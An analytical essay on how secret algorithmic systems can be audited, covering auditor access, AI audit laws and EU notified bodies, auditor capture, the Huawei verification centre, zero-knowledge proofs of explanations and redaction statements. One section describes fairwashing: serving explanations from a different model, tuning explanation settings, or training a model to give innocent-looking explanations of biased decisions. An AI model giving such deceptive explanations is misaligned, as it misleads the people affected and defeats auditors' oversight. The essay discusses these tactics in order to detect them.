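Documentary access covers records such as the training data, design decisions, test results, complaints and minutes of meetings. Casper and colleagues called this "outside-the-box" access and argued that it helps auditors to choose good tests and trace a problem to its source. In the January power cut it would have mattered more than the weights:

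| Access | What an auditor could find in the grid model | What the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How much one more registered household lowers a district's score; strange rankings for unusual districts | The reason why the woman's district had a count of zero |
| White-box | The exact ranking rule; any input that makes the model misbehave | The same error, because the model worked as its builders intended |
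| Documentary | How often anyone updates the register; who chose the five inputs and why; earlier complaints | Anything the records leave out or get wrong |

Even the documents might not have been enough, because a manual could state that staff update the register every month when they do so once a year. The auditor would have to question the staff and compare a sample of entries with real addresses to discover this. A law that grants "full access" to the model but doesn't cover people and records could therefore leave out the most useful evidence.

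An audit can be anything from two weeks of reading to years of close inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify continuously, with methods intended to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading ones. If a certificate stated the audit's level, residents would at least know how thorough the audit was without reading the evidence.

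### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. The laws cover AI in general, so both could apply to an auditor of a grid model.

California's AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, it prohibits anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an organisation needs in order to comply with state law. Applicants must describe their services, list their certifications and explain their procedures. The law does not require the agency to test applicants' competence before registering them, and the register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

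The other law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), is more selective. Under it, the agency will designate some auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations. It must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. These must take account of staff expertise, conflicts of interest and whether the auditor depends on the company it assesses. The committee's July analysis describes an earlier version of SB 813 that included a state commission and two levels of safety standard for AI systems, neither of which is in the final law.

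Both laws allow the audited company to pay the auditor, though SB 813 forbids designated organisations from accepting fees that depend on the result. Neither law requires anyone to be audited. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in CIO Dive, sees the laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

Neither law gives auditors a right to see anything. AB 1405 sensibly requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access, but the company is the only party the auditor has to give it to. If an operator refused to open its register, the auditor would have to note the refusal in the report, but the law would not require the operator to show the report to residents or the state.

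The legislature removed some protections before it passed AB 1405. In an earlier version, which AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) preserves, auditors could not take a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the final law, individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but could start one the day after it ends. The earlier version also allowed auditors to disclose confidential information only with the company's permission or in listed circumstances, such as an official inquiry. The final law has no section on confidentiality, so contracts and other laws will determine most of what an auditor must keep secret.

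AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who tell the authorities that the auditor is breaking the rules, but it does not give the same protection to employees who report a danger in the audited system.

### Illinois: compulsory audits without approved auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, requires large developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. A developer is large if it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

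Illinois requires developers to use an auditor but does not license or designate auditors, so they are not, strictly speaking, approved. The developer chooses an auditor that has relevant experience and no financial interest in the developer, and pays it a fee that cannot depend on the audit's result.

These auditors have much better access than auditors in California. They have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published with redactions. In return, the developer can make them read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict notes. These rules protect secrets, but a strict ban on notes could make it hard for auditors to compare a document with one they read a month earlier.

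The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor also checks whether the developer follows its own framework, as that part of the law requires, but a developer with a weak framework could pass this check. Similarly, an auditor of the grid operator might confirm that it updated the medical register once a year, as its policy required, without assessing whether that was often enough.

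Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it redacted and why. Officials get the redacted copy too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the complete report. The law does exempt complete reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently thought officials might obtain them.

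This could make it hard for the state to supervise auditors. A regulator who suspected that an auditor had been too lenient with its client might be able to read no more of the report than a journalist could.

### The federal proposal to license verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations.

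Only "very large" developers would need a licensed verifier. These are companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. The verifier would continuously assess whether the developer was doing enough about catastrophic risks, which goes further than checking that it follows its own framework. Developers that met lower thresholds would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, from an auditor without a licence.

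A licensed verifier could demand complete documents and speak to staff. The developer could impose only "narrowly tailored" confidentiality rules, and the verifier would have to report any serious limit on its access. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before the government saw it.

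The rules on losing a licence would also give verifiers a selfish reason to report problems in writing. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This works less well for very rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for many years before anything went wrong.

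The bill is unclear about how much of the yearly audit reports the government would see. One clause would give officials a redacted report, while another would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. The second clause would close the gap in the Illinois law.

The government, like the verifiers, could lack the necessary competence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the website LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing little to establish the office that would issue the licences. An office without enough experts might have to accept applicants' own accounts of their methods.

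Congress has not passed the bill. Trahan has since revised it, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws.

### Notified bodies in Europe

The EU has the most experience with private organisations that check products under public authority. A notified body is an organisation, usually a company, that an EU country has authorised to assess whether products meet EU safety rules. The maker chooses and pays the body. National authorities assess the body before they authorise it and monitor it afterwards.

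The AI Act adopts this system. Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess, avoid consultancy that would create a conflict of interest, employ enough skilled staff and keep what they learn confidential. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's documentation and can have full access to the training and test data if it needs them. It can ask for more tests, or run its own if the provider's tests are inadequate. It can also inspect the trained model, including its parameters, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking.

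Notified bodies mainly assess products such as medical devices, along with some biometric systems. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of safety components for critical infrastructure assess their own systems without a notified body.

| Scheme | Who approves the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | What the auditor must keep secret | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | The state registers it without a stated test of competence | The audited company, usually | Whatever the company agrees to show | Mostly a matter for contracts and other laws | The register; no duty to publish audits |
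| California, SB 813 | The state designates it for expertise | The audited company may | Whatever the company agrees to show | As above; poor cybersecurity can count against it | The criteria for designation; no duty to publish audits |
| Illinois | Nobody; the developer chooses within legal limits | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the developer's confidentiality rules cover | A summary and a redacted report |
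| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text), licensed verifiers | The Under Secretary | The developer hires it | Complete records, systems and staff, as reasonably necessary | Trade secrets and confidential business information, under narrow rules | A redacted report of the separate yearly audit |
| EU notified bodies under the AI Act | A national authority | The provider | Documents and data; the model itself as a last resort | Information obtained during the assessment | Usually details of the certificate, but not the full assessment |

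None of these schemes would guarantee that an approved auditor audits the grid operator. In California, the operator could choose to hire one. The Illinois law and the federal bill cover only the most advanced general-purpose models, and the EU would let the provider certify itself. A European market surveillance authority could still examine the model later if the model were high-risk, and an electricity regulator might have its own powers. But supporters cannot cite these schemes as proof that approved auditors already examine infrastructure on the public's behalf. A legislature that wanted to limit explanations of such systems to approved auditors would first have to set up a scheme for auditing them.

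### Assessors inside AI companies

Some auditors have recently obtained deep access without state approval. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

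OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of topics and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These agreements weaken a common argument for limiting auditors' access, which is that every outside examination is too dangerous. A grid operator would find that hard to claim when two companies with extremely valuable secrets can let outsiders work inside. They also show that approval and access are separate, because METR now has more access than AB 1405 guarantees any registered auditor.

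Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator and has legal powers, METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A company that chooses its assessors can also decide not to renew their agreement after an awkward report. OpenAI's assessors are limited to agreed topics, and the most important fault may lie outside them. With the grid model, an assessor whose topic was "the algorithm" might never have opened the medical register.

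Anthropic had earlier proposed a framework for the whole industry, in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would require evaluators to publish a review of a developer's latest risk report, including whether the report's redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could generally publish anything else, including concerns about how the developer had treated them. A legal right to publish would protect evaluators better than a company's goodwill, which could change.

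### Why an auditor might not report a fault

Overseers sometimes come to serve the people they oversee, which political scientists call capture. The simplest cause is money. The American rules against fees that depend on the result stop a company from paying extra for a clean report, but the company can still hire a more agreeable auditor next year. An auditor with one large client may care far more about keeping that client than about any single fee.

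Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

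This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers compared plants under the two systems and checked the auditors' figures. It may not fully apply to software, where a lenient auditor could be even harder to catch. A second team might need months to repeat an audit of a complex model, compared with an afternoon to remeasure a chimney's emissions, and two competent auditors could honestly disagree about the model.

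Capture can also happen without payment. Staff may hope for a job with the company or depend on its cooperation to finish their work. The conflict is more direct when a regulator lets a company's own employees do part of the certification, as the FAA did with Boeing.

The state can also have an interest in what an audit finds. The ministry that licenses auditors might also own the grid operator, or might have approved the decision to treat medical dependence as one input among five. An auditor who criticised that decision would embarrass the body that controls the auditor's licence. Paying auditors from public funds would not remove this conflict, because the public authority would be the interested party.

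California offers a mild real example. The Government Operations Agency, which will register and designate AI auditors, also contains the Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects. Under SB 813, the agency must write procedures for ending an auditor's designation, and one ground to consider is conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. A defensive official might be tempted to use that ground against a critic rather than a careless auditor. Nothing suggests that the agency intends this, and AB 1405 gives auditors notice and a chance to contest their removal from the register.

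An auditor with few clients risks more by offending one of them, and an auditor of grid models might have only one operator to audit and one state to license it. Defenders of restriction can fairly reply that many doctors in public hospitals report bad practice even though the state licenses them. But those doctors can usually find work at another hospital.

### The PIP breast implants

An officially approved auditor can miss a serious fault for years. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use.

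TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP was committing fraud, and its staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

A public authority had authorised TÜV Rheinland to do this work, so approval was not the problem. Which of the other conditions failed is less clear. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, as makers normally pay notified bodies, but that does not prove the money influenced the result. Access is a better explanation. Invoices for industrial silicone might have exposed the fraud, but the inspectors looked mainly at what PIP had prepared for them. An auditor of the grid operator would make a similar mistake by reading the register's manual without checking any addresses.

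Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The Court also held that the purpose of notified bodies' work is to protect patients, but that national law governs when patients can claim compensation. In 2021 a French appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

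The Court's distinction creates a difficulty for secret systems, because evidence that something is wrong often comes from outsiders, such as surgeons who see implants rupture. If only the operator and its auditor know how the grid model works, few people will be able to send the auditor such a warning, so there will be fewer occasions when the auditor has to look harder.

### Remedies and their limits

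After the scandal, the EU tightened its rules. Its 2017 medical devices regulation requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to makers at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. A maker can still cheat between visits, but cannot prepare for one as easily. Software auditors could also arrive unannounced and check that the model in the control room is the one they tested. They could trace a few recent decisions back to the original records, which for the January cut would have included the medical register.

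The Gujarat experiment suggests a more fundamental change, in which companies pay for audits but do not choose the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central organisation to accredit and fund evaluators of AI. This would remove much of the incentive to please a client. If the state itself uses the system, the organisation would need to be independent of the government as well as the industry. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of competent auditors, and there may be only a handful for power grids.

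The same shortage limits how strict bans on moving between auditors and companies can be. Barring people from auditing a former employer for several years would strengthen independence, but it might exclude most of those who understand the system. California's rule bars an individual from an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had a significant role at the company in the matter being examined. That seems a fair compromise, but the rule doesn't restrict which jobs auditors can take after the audit, which is harder to defend.

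Fathom, an organisation that sponsored SB 813 and supports the FRONTIER Act, puts more faith in competition. It wants the government to license several verifiers, let them improve their methods and revoke the licences of those whose work proves inadequate. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers choose among the verifiers, they may prefer the least demanding one the government tolerates. The proposal therefore depends on the government being able to recognise bad work before an accident exposes it.

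Auditors could also be held liable for carelessness. Patients were able to sue TÜV Rheinland, but the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have protected verifiers from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Some protection is defensible, because a small non-profit could not survive a claim for a regional blackout and might refuse the work. A limit on damages or compulsory insurance would address that fear while still giving auditors a financial reason to be careful.

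Certification can also protect companies from legal claims. Early versions of SB 813 would have given the developer of a certified system a defence if the system injured someone, and a later version would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. This is safer, because a developer that could escape liability with a certificate would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

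Liability works only if injured people can find out what the auditor did. Elisabeth Schmitt could describe TÜV Rheinland's failures because French inspectors had already exposed the fraud. The woman with the ventilator would need to know whether an auditor had ever looked at the medical register, but under a strict form of the proposal she could not read the report containing that information.

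## How outsiders can check an audit they cannot read

Residents who cannot read the grid operator's files need to know that the auditor examined the system the operator actually uses, because the operator might show the auditor a tidier model than the one in the control room. They also need to know that the public report matches what the auditor found, because the worst finding of an honest audit could be removed before publication.

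### How an explanation can be false

Auditors and customers often start from explanations produced by the organisation under examination. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compared such an organisation to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Because this is illegal, he tells a guest wearing white shoes that the club doesn't allow white shoes, an explanation that fits everything the guest can see.

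A company can automatically generate a false explanation for a decision. Suppose its real model uses age, the company wants to hide that, and the model refuses a customer. The company can find a second model that doesn't use age but also refuses this customer, and explain that model instead. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that such a model always exists. If there are only two possible answers, half of all the models that don't use age will give the same answer as the real one for any single customer. Someone who has only one decision and one explanation therefore cannot tell whether the company is honest.

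Customers can sometimes expose a dishonest explanation by comparing their results. In one example, two guests arrive in the same disguise, and the bouncer admits the one aged 49 but refuses the one aged 62. Something other than the disguise must have influenced the decision. Customers who find no such contradiction still cannot conclude that the explanation is honest.

To see how rare such pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They chose four features a bank might want to hide (employment, age, foreign status, and sex combined with marital status) and swapped them between real customers. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. At those rates, testers need about 107 pairs in the first case and about 1,700 in the second for a 99% chance of finding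 a contradiction. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.) A bank could also limit how many queries each customer may send.

Residents would find the grid operator even harder to catch. If the operator secretly spared the districts of its largest commercial customers, it could still tell the woman with the ventilator that a cut in her district would save a lot of power. To contradict this, residents would need the details of a very similar district that kept its power, but emergencies are too rare to provide many comparisons.

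In 2019 Aïvodji and other researchers used the name "fairwashing" for giving an unfair model explanations that make it look fair. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, draw on that work and later studies to describe several ways of manipulating explanations:

- A company can use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change the model after an audit.
- Many explanation methods depend on random samples and adjustable settings, so a company can choose the settings that give the most flattering result.
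- A company can train a model to produce harmless-looking explanations while its decisions stay biased.

According to Yadav and colleagues, studies since 2020 have shown that such manipulation is feasible in realistic settings. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found in 2024 that it is hard to audit local explanations by checking whether they are consistent with one another. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that post-hoc explanations are "highly problematic in an adversarial context", meaning one where the parties' interests conflict.

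Most of these researchers had lenders and similar companies in mind, but a manufacturer that needs to pass a safety audit also has a conflict of interest. An approved auditor with white-box access can avoid some of the danger by producing its own explanations from the model. The auditor still has to know that the operator handed over the right model.

### Matching code to products at the Huawei centre

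Britain spent years trying to solve this problem for equipment that Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied to its phone and broadband networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Its engineers looked for weaknesses in source code that the public could not see. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

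Huawei owned the centre, so outside supervision was important. From 2014 an oversight board reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. This is one of the closest real arrangements to the proposal to give detailed explanations only to approved auditors.

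The centre's engineers read source code, the text that programmers write. But the networks ran binaries, the files of device instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code, and Huawei had built these in China. To check that the binaries came from the code they had read, the engineers had to compile that code themselves and get a binary equivalent to Huawei's. If they could not, the networks might contain something they had never read.

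The NCSC considered such a match a normal result of well-managed software engineering, but the centre could not get one. Huawei had first delivered only part of its source code, and sent all of it again in 2017. Its build process also could not be repeated. After a great deal of work, Huawei and the centre rebuilt one product, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other versions that their networks did not have.

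The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that the virtual machines Huawei used to build its products contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of Huawei's tools could produce different results from the same code, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The board wrote that until Huawei corrected these problems, "it is not possible to be confident" that the code the centre had examined was the code used to build the binaries in British networks.

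The board's stated level of assurance fell as these problems emerged. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, it advised the government that any risks from Huawei "have been sufficiently mitigated", although the centre had apparently not matched the code of a single product by then. In 2018 the board wrote that it "can provide only limited assurance that all risks to UK national security" had been sufficiently mitigated, and it kept the level at "limited" in 2019.

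By the time of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the centre had matched eight builds. The board still gave "only limited assurance", partly because each match was "a bespoke project" rather than a product of Huawei's normal process. The board's 2021 report recorded further progress on matching, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The NCSC expected to give "improved technical assurance" in future, assuming a new telecoms security law would work as intended.

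The HCSEC Oversight Board stressed that matching source code to a binary gives no assurance about engineering quality or security. The centre had found many faults in the code it could read, and in 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security component, in four different versions. A later version was tidier but appeared to include code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

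The public could read all this without seeing the source code. The board said it needed to publish technical detail to justify lowering its assurance, and its members agreed unanimously that the 2018, 2020 and 2021 reports needed no confidential annex. Readers therefore knew they had "the full analysis and assessment", although the centre's reports on individual products went only to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei. This is good evidence that a government can restrict access to code and still tell the public what kinds of faults its auditors found.

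In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027 (Computer Weekly, *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*). The decision followed new American sanctions, and the NCSC was concerned that these would prevent it from giving sufficient assurance about some products, so the decision does not show that the centre had failed. Huawei had already begun to replace American components, and the centre expected to need more effort to examine the new hardware. The UK government (2022) later issued a formal direction to 35 telecoms providers about their use of Huawei's goods and services.

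The grid model would be easier to audit in one respect, because its learned weights are a file, and a hash function can turn any file into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. If someone alters even one weight, the fingerprint changes. On a surprise visit, the auditor could compare the fingerprint of the model in the control room with that of the model it tested. It would also have to check the surrounding software, including whatever supplies the count of ventilator users, and check again after every update. In 2019 the Huawei centre had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station because four operators used different ones.

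### Proving that an explanation came from the right model

Residents cannot calculate the fingerprint of a file they are not allowed to have. In the first step of a cryptographic workaround, the operator combines the model's weights with a secret random number, runs them through a mathematical function and publishes the short result, called a commitment. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, and the operator cannot later find different weights that would produce the same one.

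The random number matters most for simple models. A formula with three whole-number weights between −10 and 10 has only 9,261 possible versions. If the operator published a fingerprint made without the random number, anyone could find the weights by fingerprinting each version until one matched.

A zero-knowledge proof can then show that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else. In a traditional illustration, Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour, one being red and the other green. Ben holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the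 colours differ, but he never learns which ball is red.

Yadav and colleagues built a system, also called ExpProof, that applies this idea to explanations of confidential models. In their system the proof is a single small file, so nobody has to answer repeated questions. The explanations come from LIME, a popular method that describes how a model behaves near one case. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. It chooses the coefficients *w* that make this total as small as possible:

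Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − *w*·zᵢ)² + ‖*w*‖₁

Here zᵢ is an altered copy, f(zᵢ) is the model's output for it, and *w*·zᵢ is the simple formula's prediction of that output. The factor πᵢ gives more weight to copies close to the original case. The last term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, so LIME tends to use few of them. The inputs with the largest coefficients become the explanation.

Applied to the grid operator, the procedure would go like this:

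1. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights before anyone asks for an explanation. It also commits to a random number and fixes LIME's settings. The general design of the model is public.
2. A resident submits a case with a random number of her own. The operator's computer adds the two numbers and uses the sum to generate the altered copies, so neither side can choose copies that would give a convenient explanation.
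3. The operator's computer runs the model on the case and on every copy, fits the simple formula, and sends back the result, the explanation and a proof.
4. The resident's computer checks the proof against the published commitment. If the operator used different weights, chose its own copies or invented the coefficients, the check will fail except in a negligible fraction of cases.

Proving every step of the search for the best coefficients would take too long, so Yadav and colleagues instead prove that the result is close to the best possible. They use a related problem, called the dual problem. Any valid solution to it sets a lower limit on the total that LIME minimises. If the operator's coefficients give a total of 10.02 and a dual solution sets a lower limit of 10.00, the operator's total is within 0.02 of the minimum, however the operator found the coefficients.

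ExpProof does not involve an auditor, but it would be simple to add one. The operator could give the auditor the model's weights and the random number used to make the commitment. The auditor could then recalculate the commitment and confirm that it matched the published one. A resident who later received a valid proof would know that her explanation came from the model the auditor had examined.

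Yadav and colleagues tested the system on very small models: neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and random forests of five or six decision trees. The networks had at most 23 inputs and therefore fewer than a thousand weights. With 300 altered copies for each case, the server took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof for a neural network. The proof took at most about 0.12 seconds to check and was no larger than about 13 kilobytes. A more elaborate version of LIME, which first looks for a nearby case with the opposite result, took almost five minutes per proof.

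These times would be short enough for a letter to a resident, but too long for a controller who has minutes to act. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for all forty districts would take an hour if produced one after another. Networks in a car's braking system can be many thousands of times larger than those in the experiment, and the proof has to cover the model's output for every altered copy. Faster methods may follow, but these 2025 figures do not show that the technique was ready for large models.

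### What the proof cannot show

A valid proof would not have revealed the mistake in January, because it would only have confirmed that the committed model put the woman's district third when given a count of zero ventilator users.

The operator could also commit to a dangerous model and supply a valid proof with every explanation of it. The proof shows which model produced an explanation, not whether that model is safe. Similarly, a match between Huawei's code and its binaries did not make the code secure.

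Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a developer from training a model to give innocent explanations of biased decisions. Preventing this would require a further proof about how the developer trained the model, and other researchers have studied such proofs. LIME also only approximates the model, so the proof can confirm that the operator calculated LIME's simple formula correctly even when the formula describes the model badly.

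Controllers might also follow a different program, or ignore the ranking altogether, even while the committed model produces valid proofs. The operator could partly address this by publishing a commitment to the inputs and the ranking at the time of each power cut. Investigators could later require the operator to open the commitment, and compare its contents with the record of which lines the controllers switched off.

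The system also does not stop anyone from copying the model. The proof reveals nothing more about the weights, but the results and explanations reveal as much as they did before.

Proofs about performance may be more useful for safety than proofs about explanations. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work that used zero-knowledge proofs to verify the accuracy and fairness of confidential models. A regulator could choose test cases after the operator had committed to its weights, so the operator could not tune the model to the test. The operator could then prove its score without handing over the model, though the score would be only as informative as the test.

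### Saying what is missing from a public report

Cryptography is of little help in deciding whether a public report fairly represents a secret one, because a computer cannot calculate this kind of fairness. Auditors have a simpler tool, the redaction statement, which is a public account of what was removed from a report, why, and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

METR, which has unusually deep access to some AI companies, used private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report opens with a declaration that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies had removed nothing that was "important to our conclusions".

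METR also explained how it had applied that standard. Each company could remove or anonymise any of its own non-public information. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call". It did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had made it slower to object to redactions. It also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A statement about redactions would not normally cover those claims, because no company had removed them.

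Readers can reasonably infer that METR thinks nothing they haven't been told about would overturn its conclusions. They don't know how many passages were redacted or what most of them were about. METR's frankness is valuable because it shows readers how much depends on its judgement, but they would have learned more from a list of redactions by subject.

The industry framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would set legal rules for redacting public documents. Developers could redact them to protect trade secrets, public safety, the security of their models or national security, or to comply with the law. They would have to remove no more than necessary and note the nature of each redaction. An evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and then publicly judge the "appropriateness and materiality" of the redactions.

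A redaction is appropriate if there is a good enough reason for it, and material if the missing passage could change what a reader concludes. Suppose the grid operator published its report on the January cut with four passages removed. An evaluator might judge them like this:

| What the operator removed | Its stated reason | Appropriate? | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of critical power lines | Risk of sabotage | Yes | No; the map does not explain the ranking |
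| Names of ventilator users | Privacy | Yes | No |
| The model's exact weights | Trade secret | Debatable | Slightly; readers cannot recalculate the ranking |
| How long ago staff last checked the register | "Security-sensitive technical information" | No | Yes; it points to the cause of the accident |

In the operator's own list of redactions, the last one would have looked routine. The Illinois law on AI audits does not require anyone independent to comment on the developer's reasons. Anthropic's proposal would let the evaluator tell the public that the reason was poor and the omission important, without publishing the redacted passage. Publishing the reasons for each redaction would also help to meet Thompson's condition that citizens can debate whether a secret should exist.

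Some redactions are justified even though they hide information that would change a reader's conclusions. If the auditor found an unrepaired fault that would let a saboteur cut off a hospital, publishing it would be dangerous, but residents who read a report without it would think the grid safer than it is. Anthropic suggests a useful standard for risk reports, which is that a reader of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the overall level of risk as someone with all the information. The auditor could meet that standard by stating that a removed passage describes a higher risk than the rest of the report suggests, and that the operator will publish the passage after the repair. This would reveal that a weakness exists without telling a saboteur where it is.

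Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in keeping them workable for developers. It has voluntarily tried a similar arrangement. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, along with the redactions for the public version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on redactions and external review.

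A company could obtain a favourable review of one document and publish another, a problem similar to the one at the Huawei centre. This risk arose in the Opus 4.6 review because Anthropic sent METR one text in February and another in March, and planned to update the public report to resemble the second. METR addressed it by publishing a review of each version, explaining the differences in an appendix, and promising a new review if the public text changed in a way that materially affected its opinions.

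The public cannot check a redaction statement, so a careless or captured auditor could describe any omission as immaterial. The government could reduce this risk by having a second reader, such as a judge or an auditor with no ties to the first, examine a random sample of redactions. The first auditor could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the complete report on the day the redacted version is released. If a court obtained the complete report years later, it could recalculate the commitment to confirm that nobody had changed the text. An auditor who had dismissed the neglected register as immaterial would then have to justify that judgement to people who could read the full report.

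## What people harmed or judged by a secret system are owed

Redaction statements and cryptographic proofs may help the public trust an audit, but they do little for someone the system has already hurt. The woman with the ventilator has four claims: to know why she lost power, to contest the decision if it was wrong, to recover her losses, and to make sure the same thing doesn't happen next winter. The case for restriction rests on the assumption that these claims can be met without giving people like her the detailed explanation.

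### Why people might have a right to an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions, whether those institutions use algorithms or ordinary bureaucracy. She takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and a proposed right has to pass three tests:

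1. It protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat.
2. It is necessary, because it protects that interest better than the alternatives.
3. Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

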